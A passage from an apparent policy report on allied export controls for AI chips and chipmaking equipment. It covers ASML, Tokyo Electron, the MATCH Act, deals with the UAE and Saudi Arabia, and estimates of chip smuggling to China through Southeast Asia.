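Adding an item to a list took unanimous agreement, so one reluctant government could keep it off. A member could ask for an exception to sell a listed item to a particular customer, but for sensitive goods that also took unanimous agreement, so Washington could block a sale that a European government wanted. A government that might get an exception for a big contract had less reason to leave the group. By the 1970s the United States was asking for many of the exceptions itself.

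The consensus did not always hold. In the 1950s, members had a longer list of restricted exports for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain announced in 1957 that it would drop the extra items, and most other members followed.

The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair was a failure of enforcement. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the controllers. Toshiba Machine got its export licence by describing the machines as simpler models. An insider tipped off CoCom in 1985, but the affair only became public in 1987. Congress then restricted both companies' access to the American market, and Japan raised its penalties and hired more inspectors. Experts still disagree about how much the machines helped, because Soviet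 submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived. Neither Japan nor Norway was hedging, so even a loyal ally can fail to enforce controls if it checks its exporters too lightly.

Sweden, Austria and Switzerland made machinery and electronics that the Soviet Union wanted, but joining CoCom would have compromised their neutrality. Switzerland reached a quiet understanding with the United States in 1951 to limit strategic exports to the East, and Sweden informally restricted some sales. In the 1980s Washington threatened to withhold American technology from countries that let it leak, and Austria and Sweden tightened their rules on re-exporting it. From 1985 American law also let countries outside CoCom with comparable controls buy American goods on the same easier terms as members. None of the three countries joined CoCom, but they did much of what it asked of its members.

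Washington got much less when it tried to give orders. In 1982 the Reagan administration told American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. According to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, the administration had barely consulted its allies. Western European governments ordered their companies to resume work, and the administration lifted the sanctions a few months later.

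### Three allies and their chokepoints

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits in layers on a silicon wafer, and a lithography machine prints the pattern for each layer with light. The Dutch firm ASML has about 83 percent of the lithography market, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. Its older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these are immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer. A fab can make fairly advanced chips with them by printing each layer in several passes. ASML depends on a single supplier, the German company Zeiss, for its optics.

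Japan's Tokyo Electron makes machines that coat wafers, deposit material on them and etch it away, and other Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and wafers used in chipmaking. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix lead in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to AI processors. The Select Committee estimates that five companies sell 80 to 85 percent of the world's chip-making equipment: ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American firms Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research. The United States therefore has few governments to persuade. But Tokyo Electron competes directly with the American firms in several kinds of machine, so when those firms have to stop selling, it can supply their customers instead.

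Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea are all American allies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists Japan, South Korea and the European Union among the signatories of Pax Silica. Under the definition of hedging adopted for AI coordination, Japan is not a hedger, and the Netherlands looks similar. Both joined the American effort while protecting as much of their Chinese business as they could. South Korea comes closer to hedging because its two memory companies own large fabs in China and need goodwill from both powers. The record on equipment is therefore mainly evidence about half-hearted allies. A state that refused to take sides could have weakened the controls much more, especially if it had been the only maker of EUV machines.

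### From one set of rules to three

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips, and barred Americans from helping Chinese fabs make such chips. The Netherlands had withheld permission to sell EUV machines to China since 2019, after American lobbying, but ASML could still sell its DUV machines there. The Diplomat (2024) described the risk of acting alone as "damming half the river", and Japanese and Dutch companies did keep selling at first.

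In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with the United States that they would impose their own export controls. The three governments never published the terms, and each wrote its own rules.

| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rules in force | October 2022 | July 2023 | September 2023 |
| Main method | Lists of goods and of companies, plus a ban on supplying advanced Chinese fabs | A list of 23 types of equipment | A shorter list, mainly newer immersion lithography and some deposition machines |
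| Names China as the target | Yes | No | No |
| Servicing machines in advanced Chinese fabs | Forbidden to American firms | Allowed | Allowed |

Japan and the Netherlands did not name China in their new lists, so they could present them as ordinary security measures. But the lists restrict goods rather than customers, so a Dutch or Japanese company can usually sell an unlisted machine even to a Chinese chipmaker that American firms are barred from supplying. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points to another gap. Allied governments have not copied the American practice of applying controls abroad, so their companies may be able to trade with China through foreign subsidiaries.

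Analysts disagree about whether the allies could have done more under their own laws. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* states that the Dutch and Japanese governments cannot control goods that the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's much looser successor, does not cover, but both did so in 2023. Another CSIS report, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), distinguishes controls on listed goods, end users, end uses and services. Allies often have no equivalent of the American list of forbidden companies, but the report concludes that they can generally impose some controls outside the multilateral regimes. If that is right, missing powers explain only part of the difference, and the rest comes from governments' willingness to act and ability to enforce.

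### The foreign direct product rule

The United States also had a way to control allied machines without the allies' agreement. The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. A Dutch lithography machine, for example, contains chips made with American equipment or software. The Select Committee therefore argues that Washington can already apply the rule to any foreign chip-making machine. ChinaTalk lists fines, asset seizure and loss of access to American technology as possible penalties for a company that disobeys. A related rule covers foreign goods with a minimum share of American parts, and Washington can lower that minimum to zero.

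In October 2023 the United States used the second rule to restrict shipments of two older ASML immersion models to advanced Chinese fabs. In September 2024 the Dutch government brought those models under its own licensing, so ASML had to apply to it instead of the US government. The Dutch took on a control they had not chosen but regained the right to decide each case.

Washington made this bargain more explicit in December 2024, when it extended the foreign direct product rule to more equipment bound for China. It exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own, but not those from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. The offer resembled the one the United States had written into law for CoCom's neutral neighbours in 1985. Unless a government aligned its policy, American officials would apply American rules to its companies. The exemption did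 not require identical rules, though, so the Netherlands and Japan could still permit servicing.

### South Korea's waivers

The American rules of October 2022 would have cut off new equipment to fabs that Samsung and SK Hynix had built in China long before. The United States gave the companies a one-year exemption, then replaced it with open-ended permission in October 2023. In August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw this permission at the end of the year, but it later approved shipments for 2026 on an annual basis.

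Tran presents the waivers as an example of a state gaining time. The 2025 change shows that South Korea had little control over how long that time lasted, because Washington could withdraw the permission. Annual approval also lets American negotiators ask for something in return each year.

The waivers probably did limited harm to the controls. The equipment they let into China went to fabs that Korean companies own and run, which make memory rather than AI processors. Even the MATCH Act, the main American bill against allied suppliers, would exempt existing foreign-owned fabs in China.

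South Korea had a more direct opportunity to undercut the United States in 2023, after China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American memory maker Micron. The US government reportedly asked the South Korean government to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from replacing Micron's lost sales. The South Korean government publicly left the decision to the companies, which is about as close to hedging as any of the three allies came.

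### What China bought while the allies deliberated

Chinese buyers reacted by rushing to buy equipment. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, when the Dutch rules took effect, according to the company's quarterly results. It was 49 percent in the first quarter of 2024. China also took at least half of Japan's exports of chip-making equipment for three quarters in a row up to March 2024, according to Japanese customs figures.

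| Year | Changes in the rules | China's share of ASML's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US rules in October | 14% |
| 2023 | Japanese rules in July, Dutch rules in September | 26% |
| 2024 | Dutch licensing of two older immersion models in September | 36% |
| 2025 | Further Dutch controls, mainly on measuring equipment, in April | 27% |
| 2026 | MATCH Act before Congress | about 20%, expected |

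The first two shares come from ASML's accounts. *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (Caixin Global, 2025) reports the 2024 figure, along with shares of up to 44 percent at Tokyo Electron and 36 percent at Applied Materials. The 2025 figure is from CSIS. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives "nearly a third" for the same year, perhaps because it counts machines but not servicing. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) gives ASML's forecast for 2026.

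Only part of the rush was stockpiling. ASML said that it was delivering machines Chinese customers had ordered earlier, when it could fill fewer than half of their orders, and that customers elsewhere had postponed deliveries. Chinese companies were also building many fabs for simple chips, which the controls do not target. The fall in China's share of ASML's sales since 2024 is hard to interpret too, because demand for AI chips has raised sales to everyone else, and China could still be buying many machines with a smaller share of record revenue.

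### Delay and difference

About eleven months passed between the first American rules and the first Dutch ones, and ASML could still ship a few of its newer immersion machines to China under existing licences until the end of 2023. The machines that Chinese fabs received in that period included the more capable models, which China could no longer buy afterwards. The fabs will use them for many years, so the delay has permanently weakened the controls.

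Measured by sales, gaps in coverage weakened the controls more than delay did. ASML's revenue from China rose 40 percent, from about €7.3 billion in 2023 to €10.2 billion in 2024. If delay had been the main problem, sales should have dropped once the allied rules were in force. The Select Committee found that most of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024 went to China. These were largely older models that the rules kept from particular companies but not from the country as a whole. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), another Washington think tank, notes that such machines can produce AI chips.

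The Select Committee also found clear signs of backfilling. As Washington put more restrictions on American equipment makers, ASML and Tokyo Electron earned substantially more from Chinese companies on U.S. restricted lists. Chinese spending across all five firms reached $38 billion in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022.

But the allies did not cause all of this. Applied Materials, which works under American law, got 36 percent of its revenue from China in 2024, the same share as ASML. The Commerce Department licensed equipment for SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, even after putting it on a restricted list in 2020. The Select Committee suspects that Lam Research moved some sales from restricted companies to newer substitutes that Washington had not yet restricted. Even if the allies had matched American rules perfectly, the large gaps left by the United States would have remained.

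### Who repairs the machines

Servicing may be the most useful remaining gap in the controls. Lithography and etching machines need constant adjustment and new parts, so ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff at their customers' fabs. American firms are not allowed to do this for advanced Chinese fabs, but the Dutch and Japanese firms still can. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without servicing, and that it brings in as much as a quarter of a company's income.

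ChinaTalk itself doubts that the fabs would stop running. Most of the engineers are Chinese and live in China, so a fab could hire them if ASML left. Parts would be harder to replace. The lasers in DUV machines, for example, come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Japan's Gigaphoton, although a Beijing company might eventually supply substitutes. Chinese etching and deposition tools are already close to what advanced production requires, so a ban would hurt most in lithography.

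Servicing also matters because restricting it could partly offset the effects of delay. A government could still stop ASML from maintaining a machine it delivered in 2023, even though no government can take the machine back.

### Pressure from China

Beijing gave the allies reasons not to tighten their controls further. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its rules, China announced that it would require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. In October 2025 it announced controls on rare earths that would have covered some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers foreign goods made with American technology. It suspended the rare earth controls the following month as part of a truce with Washington. CSIS reports that regulations of April 2026 put China's export controls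 and anti-sanctions powers under one framework.

The Dutch felt this pressure directly in the dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars and appliances. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its lists, which would have included Nexperia. The Dutch government issued an order giving itself powers over the company's decisions, citing poor management and the risk of losing its technology. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and car production was disrupted as far away as Mexico, where Honda shut down factories. CSIS attributes the Dutch order partly to American pressure, which the Dutch government denied. The United States soon postponed its rule, and the Dutch suspended their order in November.

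The dispute was discouraging for governments considering tighter controls. China's retaliation hit an industry that had nothing to do with AI, and the American rule that had helped set off the dispute was gone within weeks. CSIS adds that because each EU member still enforces its own export controls, China can punish one without taking on the whole Union.

### Did coercion work better than consent?

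Many members of Congress have concluded that further attempts to persuade allies will not work. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which its sponsors introduced in April 2026, would give allied suppliers a deadline. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), a March draft that the House later amended, would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chip-making equipment and its servicing. If they did not, the United States would apply the controls to their products itself. It could lift those controls for an ally that later adopted equivalent rules, and the law would expire after five years.

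The draft allows one extension of up to 90 days for allies that are making progress, though it acknowledges that China might use the time to stockpile more. With the full extension, Chinese buyers would have 240 days' notice, or about eight months, not much less than the nine and a half months between the first American rules and Japan's.

A House committee approved an amended version of the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Supporters now want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which, Quell reports, Congress expected to take up in December. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk.

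The Dutch reply that allies decide their own export controls. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament in November 2026 that the country "will not be dictated to", although the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass. A foreign ministry spokesperson called measures that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners". Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that relays POLITICO. At the meeting, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that European controls had "no leakage".

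Šefčovič and the Select Committee may both be right about leakage, because the committee objects to what Dutch and Japanese law permits. It did not allege that ASML or Tokyo Electron had broken any law, and ASML's sales are not leaks if they comply with the law.

Others argue that the bill would backfire. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors that limits on sales would push Chinese rivals to develop their own machines faster. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* similarly says that earlier American controls "turbocharged" China's efforts to do without American equipment. The Select Committee replies that China has pursued self-sufficiency since at least 2015 and already gives it such priority that further controls would change little. Chinese equipment makers raised their share of the home market from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, but CSIS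 puts domestic lithography at about 1 percent of what China needs. The warning is therefore more convincing for etching and deposition than for lithography.

The evidence that coercion works is mixed. The most valuable control, on EUV machines, came from a 2019 Dutch licensing decision that American officials lobbied hard for but did not have to impose. Pressure also had results. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to their lists three months after the United States acted alone, and the Dutch took over the licensing of older models after the United States had begun to restrict them. In both cases the allies ended up applying their own rules. The Reagan administration did not give its allies that option in 1982, and they ordered companies to defy it.

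ChinaTalk gives reasons why the pipeline dispute may be a poor guide to chip controls. Washington has negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese for years, and the sales affect particular companies' profits, whereas European leaders in 1982 saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security. ASML also depends on American technology, so it might obey even if the Dutch government objected. But Washington would then need to monitor ASML's engineers and suppliers around the world without much help from Dutch officials. CSIS doubts that the Commerce Department has the staff to do this, because it has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier deals. Coercion could therefore produce stricter formal controls but reduce compliance with them somewhat. This fits CoCom's experience with neutral countries, which adapted when Washington combined threats with an offer they could accept.

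### What the controls achieved, and for whom

Every country home to one of the five main equipment makers imposed controls, so participation was high. The depth of the controls varied greatly between machines. ASML gave up the whole Chinese market for EUV, which it would hardly have done voluntarily, while sales of older immersion machines and servicing remained largely unrestricted. Compliance is the least certain of the three. The Select Committee explicitly did not investigate whether companies had broken the law, so the absence of allegations in its report is only weak evidence of compliance.

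A single supplier country could have ruined the coalition by staying out, but none did. China had still not produced a commercially viable DUV machine, let alone an EUV one, when the Select Committee reported in October 2025. If the Netherlands had hedged fully and sold EUV machines to China to balance its ties with Washington, it would have removed the main obstacle to advanced Chinese chipmaking. Smuggling of finished AI chips is a separate weakness that equipment controls cannot fix.

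The controls are mainly meant to serve American rivalry with China. The March draft of the MATCH Act justifies them by the effect of AI on military power, the advantage that the United States and its allies hold, and fair competition for American firms. It does not mention accidents, loss of control or any other danger from AI systems themselves. The controls also treat careful and reckless Chinese developers alike, and they place no limit on American developers.

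Export controls could still contribute to safety. If they keep the number of frontier developers small, fewer companies and governments will have to agree on any later limit. They may also give the leading developers time to be more careful, but only if those developers use their lead to slow down. A safety agreement that included China could use the same chokepoints, since records of machine sales and servicing would help inspectors estimate how many advanced chips a country can make. This would work only while China needs foreign machines, and a December 2025 rule already requires Chinese fabs to buy at least half of their equipment domestically.

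## What happens when the hedging state buys chips or passes them on?

A country that only buys AI chips can still let China use them. Traders there may send the chips on to China, data centres may rent computing power to Chinese customers over the internet, and Chinese companies may open subsidiaries that run chips locally. But the country cannot halt the supply chain, as the Netherlands could by withholding chipmaking machines.

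For years American law treated these routes differently. An advanced chip needs an American licence to enter China, wherever the shipment starts. Since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country. The Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Renting chips was generally legal, so a Chinese company could use thousands of Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre if someone else owned them. Washington did not act against this until November 2026.

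### The bargain with the United Arab Emirates

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has made unusually large concessions to keep its access to American chips. It used to run Huawei equipment and invest in Chinese technology firms, and American officials feared it would pass technology to China. In 2024 it removed the Huawei equipment to secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft, according to The Next Web, and said it had sold its Chinese holdings. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee still raised its links with China in a later report.

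In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments signed a framework on AI cooperation. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that a preliminary agreement that year would let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. The UAE promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 with the computing power of 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced processor. The approval required the company to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025).

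G42 runs these chips under compliance controls that it calls the Regulated Technology Environment, and in February 2026 it added monitoring that the United States had specified. In April the State Department acknowledged this progress and promised continued access "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department also said that G42 and its American partners were exploring a "common operating picture" as a further mechanism, although G42 had written five months earlier as if one already existed.

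The United States relaxed its controls on chip exports to the UAE in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the UAE into a group made up mostly of close allies, where it is the only member outside the multilateral export control regimes. Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies can now receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without individual licences. Other buyers there still need one, and Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) warns that press reports have overstated the change. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again. G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American firms.

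| Date | What the American side asked | What the Emirati side received | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Removal of Huawei equipment | $1.5 billion from Microsoft | Engineers can inspect the hardware |
| 2025 | Investment in the US, security measures and reporting | Approval for chips equal to 35,000 GB300s | Large investments are visible, but the reports go to the US government |
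| Early 2026 | Monitoring built to American specifications | A promise of continued access | Very little, without access to the monitoring |
| July 2026 | American ownership by April 2027, or a new application | Chips without individual licences | Ownership is fairly easy to establish |

Ownership and hardware are the easiest things to check. The Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who can in principle count chips. It is much harder to find out whether a customer who rents computing power is acting for a Chinese company, and the evidence is in the data centre's records. The US government could punish an American owner for false records more easily than a foreign one, which may be why it now cares so much about who owns G42.

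Other governments can't assume they would get the same terms if they removed their Chinese equipment. To justify the July rule, the Commerce Department cited Emirati export controls, but also the country's help in the war with Iran and its investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, President Trump's crypto company.

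Chatham House treats the UAE as aligned with the United States, not as a hedger. It calls alignment "a bet that one superpower will remain both willing and able" to provide access. G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers, and two years later Washington set a date on which its approval would lapse, so the bet looks riskier than it did in 2024.

### Saudi Arabia's Chinese model

Saudi Arabia accepted similar conditions for chips but remained free to choose its software. In November 2025, its AI company Humain received the same approval as G42, with the same security and reporting requirements. *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (Chan and Tang, 2026) reported that Humain unveiled a platform in September 2026 built on an open model from a Chinese company. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numerical settings that make it work, so anyone can download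 and run it. Humain can therefore run a Chinese model on American chips without sending hardware or computing power to China.

This kind of hedge doesn't weaken the chip controls. It would give Saudi Arabia's Humain a replacement if Washington cut off American models, but Humain would still depend on Nvidia for hardware. The choice of model matters more for safety than for export controls, because a developer can't recall an open model after someone finds a dangerous flaw in it.

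### Policing in Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia could lose a lot from strict policing. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that some projects depend on demand from Chinese firms. Until November 2026, a Malaysian data centre generally needed no American licence to import advanced chips unless its owner was Chinese.

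In March 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips arriving there, and Malaysia's trade minister set up a task force (Fortune, 2025). In June the Malaysian government began checking press reports that Chinese engineers had brought data to Malaysia to build AI models on Nvidia servers (Fortune, 2025). In July it required companies to get a permit before exporting or transshipping American AI chips. The permit rule covers hardware that leaves the country, so it does not affect Chinese customers who use the chips inside Malaysia, which is the business Malaysian data centres most want to keep.

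Singapore is mainly a place where companies buy chips for use elsewhere. In February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would use the servers they bought. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists about 15,600 chips worth $390 million under the names in those cases. Singapore does not consider itself bound to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. The fraud charges let it keep hedging, because it could act against suspected smuggling and support the controls without adopting American policy as its own.

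A larger case is still unresolved. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore with data centres in Malaysia, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026). Epoch AI cites reporting that these imports contained at least 136,000 processors, while Nvidia took inventory and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but under Epoch AI's model it is also possible that none did.

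### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought enough chips into China by the end of 2025 to match the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating the same quantity from both ends of the trade. For chips leaving legitimate supply chains, it added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, but the share could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. The real volume would be ten times the detected volume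 at 10 percent and 1.25 times at 80 percent. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips sold inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. It assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. With buyers who bypass dealers included, the median estimate is 700,000 chips.

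Other estimates are similar in size. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. ChinaTalk put the total for 2024 and 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method for counting dealers, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

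Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. The smaller is Megaspeed, and the larger began inside an American company. In March 2026 the US Justice Department unsealed charges against three people connected to the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly conspiring to ship $2.5 billion of AI servers to Chinese customers, according to FDD (2026). The indictment explicitly traces only about $510 million of servers to China. If the allegations are true, better checks in transit countries might have caught the shipments, but so might better checks by the seller.

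Trade statistics point to Malaysia more directly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could differences in how the two countries record trade. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, and exporting countries record where they were sent. If a server made in Malaysia reaches China through Hong Kong, China may therefore count it as an import from Malaysia while Malaysia counts it as an export to Hong Kong.

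### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have governed chip exports to the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea | Almost unlimited |
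| Second | Most of the world, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia | A national quota of roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, with more for approved companies |
| Third | China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes | Almost none |

A second-tier government could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington aligning its export controls with American ones. Companies could get larger allowances by meeting security standards. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the general offer as access for those willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations". The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

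The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. Chip companies and partner governments had protested. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would burden American firms and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The objection about status had some merit, since the second tier grouped Poland, Switzerland and Israel with countries that had much closer ties to China.

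### What governs exports now

The United States formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule only on 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main provisions. Together with the measures that remain in force, it produces the following system:

- Exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction.
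- Exports to countries on older American security lists also need a licence. Saudi Arabia is one of them.
- In the UAE, the buyers that Washington has approved by name need no licence, and everyone else does.
- A data centre anywhere in the world needs licensed chips if it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country.

The limit for data centres is 12 million on the American government's scale of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them, far too few to train a frontier model. Chinese companies can still rent abroad for everyday uses. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster calls the Commerce Department's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

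Malaysia has both cooperated and resisted. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data-centre operators to comply. He also asked Washington to explain how the rule applies to services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it officially received the requirements. The government is also considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of high-end chips, according to Park's *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (2026).

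After the United States took action against entities in Malaysia, the Malaysian government prepared to warn data centres about US-blacklisted firms. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips in the state of Johor for Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the US chip export rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

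Despite Anwar's refusal, the rule still requires an exporter to get a licence before sending Nvidia chips to a Chinese-owned or Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor. But Malaysia can withhold help with enforcement, such as inspections and customer records, and American officials would find it hard to track computing power rented inside the country without it.

### Did tiering reward alignment?

The tiers never took effect, so nobody knows how the second-tier countries would have reacted, but the prospect of them may have caused a rush to buy chips. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. But Malaysia was also building many data centres at the time, and smuggling may explain some of the increase.

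As written, the tiers mostly rewarded countries that were already American allies. Even after G42 removed its Huawei equipment, the UAE would have stayed in the second tier, though G42 might have qualified for a larger allowance. The UAE has done much better under the individual deal that replaced the tiers. The November rule is a less encouraging precedent, because it puts Singapore, which prosecutes suspected smugglers, under the same licence requirement as its neighbours. A government has little reason to spend money and annoy China by policing its traders if it expects the same treatment whether or not it does so.

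Exclusion would more plausibly push countries towards Chinese software than Chinese chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Only about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including what China makes itself, so Beijing would have to export chips that its own companies badly want. But other countries can download Chinese open models without leaving China any worse off.

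For now, a country that loses access to Nvidia is more likely to have fewer data centres than to fill them with Huawei chips. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, predicted that the November rule would reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asia's data centres, without assuming a switch to Chinese chips. This gives Washington strong leverage while Chinese chips are scarce, but harsh treatment now may still persuade governments to switch later, when they have a choice.

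### Is Washington the larger leak?

The United States has itself allowed large sales of AI chips to China, which makes it awkward to blame hedging states for China's progress. Until April 2025, Nvidia could sell China the H20, which it had designed to stay within the export limits. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers bought about 1.5 million H20s.

| How China obtained computing power | H100-equivalents | Range |
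|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign suppliers | more than 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| H20s alone, included in the figure above | about 224,000 | |
| Smuggling, as Epoch AI estimates it | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Smuggling, as ChinaTalk estimates it | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

Legal sales and smuggling are therefore of the same order of magnitude, and the ranges overlap too much to say which is larger. The comparison probably understates the value of legal sales because, according to ChinaTalk, the H20 is weak at the arithmetic this unit measures but very good at running finished models, for which it may even beat an H100. However, Epoch AI estimates that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which is considerably more powerful than anything China could buy legally.

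These figures exclude computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. If Southeast Asian data centres rent them a lot of it, hedging states have contributed more to China's AI than the smuggling estimates suggest, although American rules allowed most of this business until November 2026.

The United States loosened its limits on legal chip sales to China again in January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. Exports of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. An H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, so American officials would have to license about 660,000 of them to match the median smuggling estimate. They could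 approve far fewer, and China, which restricted imports of the H20 after the United States had allowed sales to resume, may not want them all.

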